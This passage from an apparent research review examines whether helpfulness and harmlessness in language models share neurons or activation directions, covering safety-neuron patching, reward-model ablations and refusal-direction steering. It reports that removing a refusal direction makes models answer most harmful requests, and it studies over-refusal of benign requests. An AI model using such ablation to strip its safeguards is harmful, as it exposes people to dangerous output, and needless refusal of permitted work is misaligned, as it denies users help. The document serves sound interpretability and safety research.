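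An assistant's behaviours may still change together even when a reward model scores them separately. In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 in *From Constitutions to Control* to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its models into 329 separately scored criteria, of which they used 89. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores. For each choice of weights, they picked the highest-scoring of several candidate responses to every prompt and fine-tuned three open-weight models on the selected responses.

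Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of request left out of the training data. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments changed the models' political lean but had little effect on harmfulness. The method could therefore change some behaviours almost independently of each other, but not helpfulness and harmfulness.

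The fixed weights may explain much of this. Gaebler and colleagues rewarded fulfilment equally on every prompt, and a working answer to a dangerous request both fulfils it and causes the harm. A gate like ArmoRM's could lower the weight on fulfilment for dangerous prompts only. If the same models then became more helpful without becoming more harmful, the link between helpfulness and harmfulness would have come from the reward and not from a shared component inside the models.

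## Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Even if the reward lets helpfulness and harmlessness vary separately, a component inside the model could still link them. Two research teams looked for such a link among neurons, and both found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness involve many of the same neurons. Both also found that the two kinds of training can push those neurons in opposite directions, which would explain a trade-off more readily than a joint gain.

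### Finding the neurons that safety training changes

Researchers at Tsinghua University posted the first of these studies in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on ordinary chatbot conversations, then used DPO to train each model for harmlessness on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons.

To find the neurons behind the safety gain, they ran the models from before and after the DPO training on the same text and gave every neuron a score:

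change score = √(average of (activation after − activation before)²)

The average covered responses to 200 prompts, or about 40,000 activations per neuron. A neuron scores zero if its activations are the same before and after training, even if it is very active.

They then tested the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores by patching. A response contains many tokens, so a single patch wasn't enough. At each step, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the chosen neurons' activations into the earlier model, let the earlier model produce the next token, and repeated the process on the longer text. The result is a share of the safety gain:

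restored share = (patched score − original score) / (safety-trained score − original score)

The 20,000 neurons make up 3% to 6% of each network, and patching them restored over 90% of the safety performance without harming general ability. The effect faded quickly when the team instead patched 20,000 neurons from lower in the ranking. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the rankings had correlations above 95%.

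This patch runs from the new model into the old one, so it tests sufficiency. Measuring the mediated share requires the opposite patch, and that share could be much lower than 90% if other parts of the network act as backups.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found a much less concentrated effect. So-called toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and the rest came from shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Both results can be right, because the Tsinghua team chose neurons by how much they changed. Neurons chosen this way will necessarily account for much of the training's effect, whether or not they have anything else in common. In Llama 2, some of the top safety neurons promote conjunctions, closing brackets or words about food.

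The team also trained a classifier to predict harmful responses from the activations of 1,500 safety neurons. It was right 79.4% of the time, but a classifier using random neurons from the same layers was right 78.8% of the time. Information about harm is available almost anywhere in these networks, and the safety neurons differ from the others in their effect on the response.

### Do unrelated goals use the same neurons?

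The Tsinghua team repeated the procedure with seven preference datasets, two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for information extraction (pulling structured facts out of text). They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with each other and much less with the rest.

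The comparison with reasoning matters because models trained from one backbone inherit the same highly active neurons, so any two goals might seem to share them. The change score only partly corrects for this. The team trained with (IA)³, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a multiplier for each neuron. A multiplier of 1.1 changes an activation of 2 by 0.2 but an activation of 0.1 by only 0.01, so active neurons still tend to rank higher. That bias should affect reasoning too, so the lower correlation with reasoning suggests that something more specific links safety and helpfulness.

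Some of the neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness may simply handle conversational prose. The data for both consist largely of everyday questions and conversational replies, unlike the data for mathematics, code or information extraction. Training the same model to prefer formal or humorous replies would be a closer control than those tasks, since it would keep the conversational style and change the goal.

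The datasets also varied in size. One reasoning dataset had 984 examples, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets had more than 42,000 each. A short training run can produce an unreliable ranking, and the team attributed odd results for Gemma to the small size of a safety dataset, which had only 740 examples. But even that dataset fitted the pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral, so size probably isn't the whole explanation.

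Another way to deal with the shared neurons is to identify those a model needs for general purposes and separate them from the safety neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, 2025) calls these general-purpose neurons foundation neurons. Tuning safety neurons reduced the harmful score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0, and separating them from the foundation neurons helped preserve safety during later fine-tuning. This suggests that not all safety neurons are general-purpose, although a lower harmful score can also come from refusing more often.

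Reasoning is also not a fully neutral comparison. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) described removing reasoning-related neurons from models that had received further training. This made harmful responses much rarer, while removing random neurons had no effect. Reasoning neurons can therefore influence safety even if few of them would rank near the top for safety.

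### Swapping activations between a safe model and a helpful one

The Tsinghua team's most useful experiment on joint gains compared a model trained for harmlessness with one trained for helpfulness. The two models shared around 15,000 of their most-changed neurons. If each model's list had 20,000 neurons, two lists drawn at random from Llama 2 would share only about 1,100, or somewhat more after allowing for clustering in particular layers.

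The researchers copied the activations of these shared neurons from one model into the other, in both directions. They scored responses to questions from BeaverTails with the reward (helpfulness) and cost (harm) models from *Safe RLHF*. These are the preprint's figures:

| Model | Activations copied | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Helpfulness into safety model | +9.3 | +9.7 |
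| Llama 2 | Safety into helpfulness model | −3.5 | −12.9 |
| Mistral | Helpfulness into safety model | +7.3 | +7.4 |
| Mistral | Safety into helpfulness model | −1.1 | −11.9 |
| Gemma | Helpfulness into safety model | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemma | Safety into helpfulness model | −2.9 | −8.3 |

For scale, a list of pranks to play on a senile person had a cost of 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance had a cost of −19.6. The changes in Llama 2 were about a quarter of the difference between these two costs.

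Changing the shared neurons altered both scores in every model, so the neurons causally affect both behaviours. But all six patches raised one score and lowered the other. The team concluded that safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons, which is why training for one tends to reduce the other.

The shared neurons do not account for the whole difference between the two Llama 2 models. If they did, copying helpfulness activations into the safety model would turn it into the helpfulness model, and the reverse patch would exactly undo the change, lowering reward by 9.3 and cost by 9.7. The reverse patch actually lowered reward by 3.5 and cost by 12.9, so other neurons must also matter or interact with the shared ones. In Mistral, the patch towards safety lowered cost by 11.9 and reward by only 1.1. That is a much smaller loss of reward, relative to the drop in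 cost, than the first patch would predict if the neurons simply traded one goal against the other.

The choice of prompts makes a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness more likely. BeaverTails contains many questions whose direct answers are harmful, so a patch that made the model more willing to answer in general would raise both reward and cost scores. Patching the same neurons and scoring helpfulness on ordinary requests would show whether the helpfulness activations also improve harmless answers. If they did not, the patch would mostly have changed the model's willingness to answer.

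The swap also needs to be compared with swaps of an equal number of random neurons, and of neurons important for only one goal. Without these comparisons, it can't show that the conflict is specific to the shared neurons, because copying activations between models might well disturb the models in a similar way whichever neurons were chosen.

### Shared neurons can conflict in a patch and still allow a joint gain

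Opposite effects under patching do not mean that the neurons can serve only one goal at a time. Suppose two goals depend on the activations a and b of the same two neurons:

safety = a + b

helpfulness = a − b

Both scores depend on both neurons, so the overlap is complete. Training for safety alone might produce a = 1 and b = 1, which gives a safety score of 2 and a helpfulness score of 0. Training for helpfulness alone might produce a = 1 and b = −1, which swaps the scores. Copying the helpfulness activations into the safety model then lowers safety by 2 and raises helpfulness by 2, much as in the Tsinghua experiment.

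But a model with a = 2 and b = 0 scores 2 on both. It is more helpful than the safety model and no less safe, and it uses the same neurons that seemed to be in conflict. The patch showed the values that two separate training runs ended with, and neither run was optimized for both goals.

The example also shows that two goals can share neurons without sharing a mechanism, because a neuron can take part in several features. Here, the goals involve the same neurons but depend on directions at right angles to each other, (1, 1) and (1, −1). An experimenter could change either score separately by patching along these directions instead of replacing whole neurons. Neither team did this for the shared neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova did train individual models on both goals, which at least shows whether training can find a combination that serves both.

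### Fifty-four reward models

Their experiment used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They turned each pretrained model into reward models using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. Three random seeds for each combination gave 54 reward models.

The models trained on only one goal behaved in nearly opposite ways, as their results on XSTest's matched safe and dangerous requests show. Each figure is the share of cases where the reward model gave the right response the higher score, and guessing would give 50%.

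| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

A reward model that preferred every refusal would score 100% when refusing was correct and 0% when answering was correct. The harmlessness specialists came close to this, while the helpfulness specialists came close to preferring every answer. Only the mixed models were reasonably good at preferring whichever response suited the request.

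Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models often did worse than the better specialist on a given test, which they take as evidence that the goals interfere. The mixed models did score lower than the better specialist in both XSTest columns. But a specialist that wins by always preferring refusals has not learned to recognise dangerous requests, so part of what the mixed models lost was a bias that happened to suit the test. Averaged over the two columns, the mixed models gained more than 20 points.

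The same bias may explain another finding. On an adversarial test of helpfulness that includes an attractive answer that doesn't follow the user's instructions, the harmlessness specialists chose correctly 74% of the time and the helpfulness specialists only 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. However, the harmlessness specialists scored just 18% on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, far below chance. If they just gave lower scores to answers that looked helpful, they would fail the easy test and do well on the adversarial one, even if they couldn't detect deception.

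### How much overlap to expect

Tanwar and Atanasova counted the top tenth of neurons by average activation as important. The two specialists' lists of important neurons overlapped by about 50% (neurons on both lists as a share of those on either), compared with 30% for random lists matched by layer. The random lists overlap that much because each specialist's important neurons cluster in the late layers.

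Ranking neurons by average activation is especially likely to pick up ones that are active on almost any text, and matching by layer doesn't correct for this. The study has no reward models trained for an unrelated goal, so it lacks the Tsinghua team's comparison with reasoning and information extraction.

One of its results is a reason for caution. The overlap between the harmlessness specialists and the mixed models was also about 50%, although both were trained on harmlessness data. If the measure mainly captured a common goal, this pair should have overlapped more than two specialists with different goals. The overlap between the helpfulness specialists and the mixed models was slightly higher, at 60%.

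Comparing models that differ only in their random seed would give a baseline for these figures. The Tsinghua team found overlaps above 95% in such a comparison, but they used a different ranking and training method, so the reward models may not reach a similar figure. An overlap of 50% between the two goals would be close to the baseline if repeated training for one goal reached only 55%, but far below it if repeated training reached 95%.

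The ranking also doesn't match how a reward model chooses between two responses. The choice depends on the difference between their scores, so a neuron with an activation of 5 on both contributes nothing directly to it. Activations on preferred and rejected responses were very similar, typically differing by less than 0.01. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that are active while the model processes a conversation. To learn whether those neurons matter for choosing the better response, the researchers had to intervene on them.

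### Zeroing shared and unshared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova set different groups of neurons to zero in the mixed models. Before the ablation, average accuracy was 61.0% on the harmlessness tests and 50.5% on the helpfulness tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
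| Important for harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Important for helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

This looks like what a shared mechanism would produce, since removing one group of neurons damages both abilities. Part of the difference comes from the size of the groups. With an overlap of 50%, two lists of 900 neurons have 600 in common and 300 unique to each, so the shared group is twice as large as either unique group. The difference in size alone would not explain a loss of 10.0 points compared with 1.2.

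The results for individual tests suggest that zeroing the shared neurons may simply have acted like random noise added to every score, moving accuracy towards chance. On XSTest, it lowered accuracy by 25.5 points when the model should refuse and by 5.8 when it should respond, which brought both figures closer to 50%. But on an adversarial test where the mixed models had scored only 20.5%, it raised accuracy by 15.4 points.

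This also weakens an argument based on the specialists. When Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the harmlessness specialists' most important neurons, accuracy fell by about 12 points on average on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. They conclude that these neurons promote harmlessness and suppress helpfulness. But the specialists had started far above chance on many harmlessness tests and far below chance on several helpfulness tests. Zeroing the neurons could produce similar losses and gains just by moving scores toward chance, even if the neurons didn't suppress helpfulness.

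The small averages for the unshared neurons are also misleading because opposite changes can cancel out. Zeroing the neurons important only for harmlessness lowered accuracy on XSTest by 5.0 points where the model should refuse and raised accuracy by 6.2 points where it should respond. Accuracy where the model should respond moved away from 50%, so blurring is not a good explanation. These neurons seem to favour refusal, even though averaging the two changes makes them appear unimportant for both goals.

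An experimenter could separate the loss of useful information from general disturbance by zeroing equally large groups of random neurons from the same layers. Tanwar and Atanasova included random neurons when they tested their ranking and found that the highly ranked neurons mattered more, but they did not include random neurons when they compared the shared and unshared groups.

They also tried replacing activations with their average instead of zero, which should disturb the network less. In the largest mixed model, zeroing the top neurons reduced accuracy on Anthropic's data to 48%, about the same as guessing. Substituting the average left it at 72%, close to the model's validation accuracy of 73%, so much of the damage here seems to have come from the zeros themselves. But accuracy with averages ranged from 7% to 72% across the six mixed models, and the researchers preferred zeroing because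 its results varied less.

The effects differed between models even with zeroing. Zeroing the top neurons reduced average accuracy on the harmlessness tests by 24.5 points in the largest SmolLM2 harmlessness specialist, but changed it by only 0.2 points in GPT-2 Large. The researchers regard the GPT-2 Large result as a peculiarity of that model.

### Patching the two specialists into the mixed model

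The patching experiment tests more directly whether the shared neurons work together or against each other. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness specialist and then, separately, from the harmlessness specialist. They scored the result +1 if both patches changed accuracy on a test in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

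| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, compared with shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Unshared | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, compared with unshared | 0.000 | +0.019 |

The random neurons control for general disturbance. Copying activations from a different network could disturb the mixed model in much the same way whichever specialist they came from, which would produce positive scores, as the random patches did on the harmlessness tests. The shared neurons produced a clearly negative score, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for their effect.

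If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.500 would mean that the two specialists pushed in opposite directions in 75% of cases. The score of −0.039 on helpfulness tests would mean 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The evidence for conflict therefore comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests. Both scores are based on just eight tests and six pretrained models, and they reflect the direction of each change but not its size.

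Most of the harmlessness tests ask a reward model to choose between refusing and answering. One specialist nearly always preferred refusals, and the other nearly always preferred answers. If the shared neurons carried those preferences into the mixed model, the patches would have opposite effects on these tests and no consistent pattern on tests of mathematics or following instructions. The results fit this fairly well. The conflict Tanwar and Atanasova describe between two broad goals may therefore be largely about whether to refuse.

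### Larger models and other ways of sharing

All of these models are small by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that training on both goals hurt larger reward models less, and the new results partly agree. In SmolLM2, mixed models were about 6 percentage points less accurate on their validation data than the average of the two specialists at the smallest size, 4 points at the middle size and 1 point at the largest. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points. Neither team's results show whether the neurons in a much larger model would overlap as much or conflict as strongly. The obvious test would be to repeat the patching across a wider range of sizes within one model family.

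Developers may be able to avoid some of the conflict in shared neurons by choosing which neurons to train. *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, a project on how safety training changes models, reports that using the 20% of units that are redundant in a pretrained model as an "alignment budget" can minimise the loss of other abilities. If this also works for helpfulness, some of the conflict comes from which neurons training happened to use.

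Shared neurons can also serve compatible goals. *Who Transfers Safety?*, presented at ICML 2026, identified neurons that regulate safety in several languages. The paper first found safety neurons for each language, tested their effect on refusals by activating and suppressing them, and then looked for the ones that languages had in common. Refusing a dangerous request calls for the same decision in Swahili as in English, so there is little reason for the two languages to require conflicting behavior from a shared neuron.

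A joint gain would need shared neurons of this cooperative kind, at least for the change that produced it. The Tsinghua team's patching method could test for them in a model that has become both safer and more helpful. An experimenter would copy the most-changed neurons from that model into its predecessor, in small groups, and score responses to benign and dangerous requests separately. If one group raised both scores and random groups did not, it would be a good candidate for a shared mechanism. The experimenter would then measure how much of each gain that group mediates.

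## The refusal direction and over-refusal

The conflict that Tanwar and Atanasova found in reward models was largely about whether to refuse. In chat assistants, a single direction in the activations can control much of that decision. Arditi and colleagues used the difference in means to find such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Projecting the direction out at every layer and token made refusals much rarer, and a separate classifier labeled far more of the responses unsafe. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits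 of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. In some models, it was only partly necessary. On another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 62.9% of the time without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 4.4% of the time with it. So the model had some other way to avoid harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

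### One control with opposite effects

Refusal is only one part of harmlessness, but it affects both harmlessness and helpfulness scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, removed a refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This made the model much less safe, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 93.0%. It also made the model more helpful on harmless requests that look dangerous, taken from OR-Bench, where compliance rose from 14.8% to 100%.

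The hypothetical assistant from the section on trade-off curves shows why. It refuses requests with a suspicion score above 1, and benign requests average 0. If the score is the activation's component along a direction u, steering with strength a adds the same amount to every request:

u · (x + a u) = u · x + a

Adding 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.5, so the assistant refuses more harmful requests and more benign ones. Adding 3 makes it refuse almost everything. Removing the direction sets every score to 0, so the assistant refuses nothing.

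The refusal direction is therefore a shared mechanism in the sense used here, but it produces a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Training could still improve both by moving the representations of harmful requests further along the direction and those of benign requests back. Steering can't do this, because it adds the same vector to both.

Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the refusal direction damaged general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. These results separate refusal from general ability, but not from helpfulness as users rate it, because the tests didn't use the models' chat format and nobody rated how useful the responses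 were.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of prompt in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts involve hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others ask for things the model can't do, treat it as a person, or leave out information it needs to answer.

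Each category has one direction, computed from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. The paper describes cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical in Gemma. The median is about 0.57, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range. The cosine was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, and −0.06 between incomplete requests and the XSTest category. Directions computed from repeated samples of the same category nearly always had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories.

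A cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence of a common mechanism here, because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the mean activations for benign prompts, hate speech and incomplete requests are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are all equally far apart. Subtracting the benign mean gives refusal directions of (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. Two categories can therefore have this cosine even if all they share is that they differ from the benign prompts. The much higher cosines among the safety categories are harder to explain by the shared benign prompts.

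Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and scored them on 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 benign. The unaltered model had refused half of each group. For four of the directions in Gemma, the table shows the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
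| Help with crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as one control, with nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal. This is true at high strength, but there the models refuse almost everything, and any direction that influences the decision to refuse would eventually cause that. At strength 30, refusal of harmful requests ranged only from 91% to 99% across the 11 directions, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. They acknowledge that the trade-off curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

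Steering at strength 10, the weakest tested, appeared to improve both harmlessness and helpfulness. Refusals rose from 50% to about 94% on the harmful requests and fell from 50% to about 24% on the benign ones. The way the prompts were selected is a more likely explanation than better judgment. Half of them were included because the unsteered model had got them wrong, so a second run under slightly different conditions would tend to look better. That would also explain why 11 different directions gave almost the same result. Rerunning the model on these prompts without steering would show which explanation is right.

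The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. In one test on Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made every refusal cite the model's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear, even though the prompts were openly harmful. Users might well rate these replies differently, so two interventions with the same refusal rates could differ in helpfulness.

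### What remained after removing the safety direction

Removing a direction derived from safety prompts left Gemma refusing 34% to 45% of prompts in the four non-safety categories, compared with 0% to 15% in the other categories. The difference was less clear in the other two models. Llama, for example, refused 11% of incomplete requests but 43% of one set of safety prompts. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on Gemma's behavior, which makes the results for the other two models harder to interpret.

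The remaining refusals have been taken as a sign of additional components, but the direction may also have been a poor estimate of a common one. In Gemma, removing a direction built from one set of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 75.8% of refusals on a mixed test, while removing one built from another set in the same dataset stopped 1.8%. Because the effect depends so much on the choice of prompts, a failed removal is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. Directions built from more carefully chosen prompts worked more widely, and removing the best one for each model stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals.

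Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign ones it answered. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues describe these as a shared core, supplemented by features for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

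The size of that core is uncertain. Few features are active on each token, so a list of 1,000 may include many with little connection to refusal, and the shared benign pool would again increase the overlap. Steering with only the top ten features for each category provides better evidence. It generally raised refusal and over-refusal together, while steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

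If this account is right, a model might have one detector for requests about poisons and another for missing information, both feeding a common decision to refuse. Steering along either detector's direction would produce more refusals, so counting refusals wouldn't show which detector was steered. Joint gains are ambiguous in the same way, because two training methods could produce equal gains through different detectors.

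### Refusing for lack of knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal with better controls. A model might refuse to find a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts. The four prompts in each set shared a topic and format, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each.

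The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Each direction was computed with its own benign prompts, so a shared set of prompts cannot explain the similarity. A probe trained on safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal seem to share a large component but also have some parts of their own.

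That common component could raise helpfulness and harmlessness scores together. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness raters preferred responses that were both honest and helpful. A model that became more willing to refuse might invent fewer facts about fictional people and also give fewer dangerous answers. Both scores could then rise on a test with many unanswerable questions. On ordinary questions with clear answers, the same change would only make the model less helpful.

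### One direction is enough, but it isn't the only one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for vectors whose addition caused refusals and whose removal stopped them, while leaving responses to harmless requests largely unchanged. They then extended the search to whole cones of directions:

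r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, and the search is meant to find a cone in which every direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although performance often became less reliable as they added dimensions.

Two refusal directions can be at right angles without being independent. Removing one also weakened the other in later layers, because the network mixes them as it computes. The researchers therefore searched for directions that could each be removed with little effect on how strongly the others were present. They found several, each of which still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together stopped more refusals.

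Searching for a direction that produces a chosen effect may turn up one that the model does not normally use, a risk that Makelov and colleagues identified. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text could suppress one of the directions.

On XSTest, steering with a learned direction led to more refusals of harmful requests at any given level of over-refusal than steering with a difference in means. Removing the learned direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points across seven models, compared with 5.6 points for the difference in means. Some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

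*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it, so that adding more brings little improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to cause or suppress safety refusals, but three ways of extracting it gave different directions that worked about equally well. This finding need not conflict with the results above, because one direction can be sufficient even when many others would also work.

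The answer also depends on the kind of refusal. When a model had instructions to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably control its refusals.

Several directions that are each sufficient for refusal can act as backups for one another, so each may have a low mediated share even if training worked through all of them. In models that reason before answering, the chain of thought is another route to refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering worked less well when the chain of thought was fixed than when the model could rewrite it. A compliant chain of thought taken from a steered run also influenced the answer after steering stopped. An experimenter who fixes only the activations along a refusal direction could miss this influence.

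### Reducing over-refusal alone

Over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests have different directions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, measured a cosine of 0.41 between them in Llama-3.1-8B. If one direction controlled both, a uniform reduction in over-refusal would always reduce safety somewhat. Many of the over-refusals in their study came from harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas.

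Over-refusal may not have a single direction either. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found that a direction built from over-refusals in XSTest had a cosine similarity of about 0.53 with the main direction for refusing harmful requests, but only 0.15 with directions for over-refusal in their other data. These figures are rough because the XSTest direction came from just 23 refused prompts.

Maskey and colleagues compared removing the general refusal direction with steering tailored to each task. The general method reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25% and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. The tailored method eliminated over-refusal but still reduced refusal of harmful requests to 30%, which is a better trade-off but far from cleanly separating the two kinds of refusal. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from only two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation.

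Wang, Hu and colleagues got a cleaner result by splitting the over-refusal direction. They subtracted the part that lay along the direction for refusing harmful requests and removed only what was left. These are their initial results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench requests answered | Safe XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
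| Harmful refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Over-refusal | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Over-refusal, without the common part | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

The common part accounts for most of the damage to safety. Without it, the over-refusal direction still made the model answer many more harmless requests. The paper's main results for the same model are slightly less favourable: compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4% on harmful requests and from 13.6% to 42.4% on a hard subset of safe XSTest requests.

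Across five models, this method raised compliance on OR-Bench by 13 to 51 points. Two of the models also answered slightly fewer requests from one harmful set, which is technically a joint gain, but the differences were only one or two of 128 prompts. The method mainly raised helpfulness, with little loss of safety on ordinary harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering against over-refusal can weaken safety much more when the harmful requests are adversarial.

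## Recognising harm and refusing as separate signals

The hypothetical assistant in earlier sections used one suspicion score both to judge a request and to decide whether to refuse it. Real chat models seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model can refuse a request that its activations represent as harmless, and answer one that they represent as harmful. If both mistakes happen because refusal depends too weakly on the model's judgement of harm, strengthening that dependence should make the model both safer and more helpful. Two methods from 2026 attempt this.

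### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction, such as a marker that ends the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often without these tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

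The researchers used harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered as reference groups, then checked which group the model's mistakes resembled more.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to answered requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

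The activations group by harmfulness at the earlier position and by whether the model then refuses at the later one. Zhao and colleagues raise the counterargument that the later activations might still reflect harmfulness, if the model answers some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless.

The earlier position, the last word of the instruction, has a problem too. The activation there carries information about the word itself, so harmful requests may group together partly because they end in more alarming words, such as "bomb" rather than "cake".

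### The reply inversion test

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. The cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by counting refusals. They needed a question that a model would answer differently depending on whether the added direction signalled harm or refusal.

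Their reply inversion test describes what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and then asks whether the prompt could cause harm. The model has to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word that models often use when refusing. The researchers' two examples show the typical results:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
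|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

If the refusal direction encoded whether a request is harmful, adding it should have produced "Certainly" for the cake request and left the answer as "Certainly" for the bomb request. It produced "No" for both, as we would expect if the direction simply makes words of refusal more likely.

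That preference for "No" also limits what the test can show. The refusal direction could make the cake seem somewhat more harmful to the model but also push it so strongly towards "No" that its answer stayed the same. Asking the model to reply "A" or "B" would avoid the problem, since neither letter sounds like a refusal.

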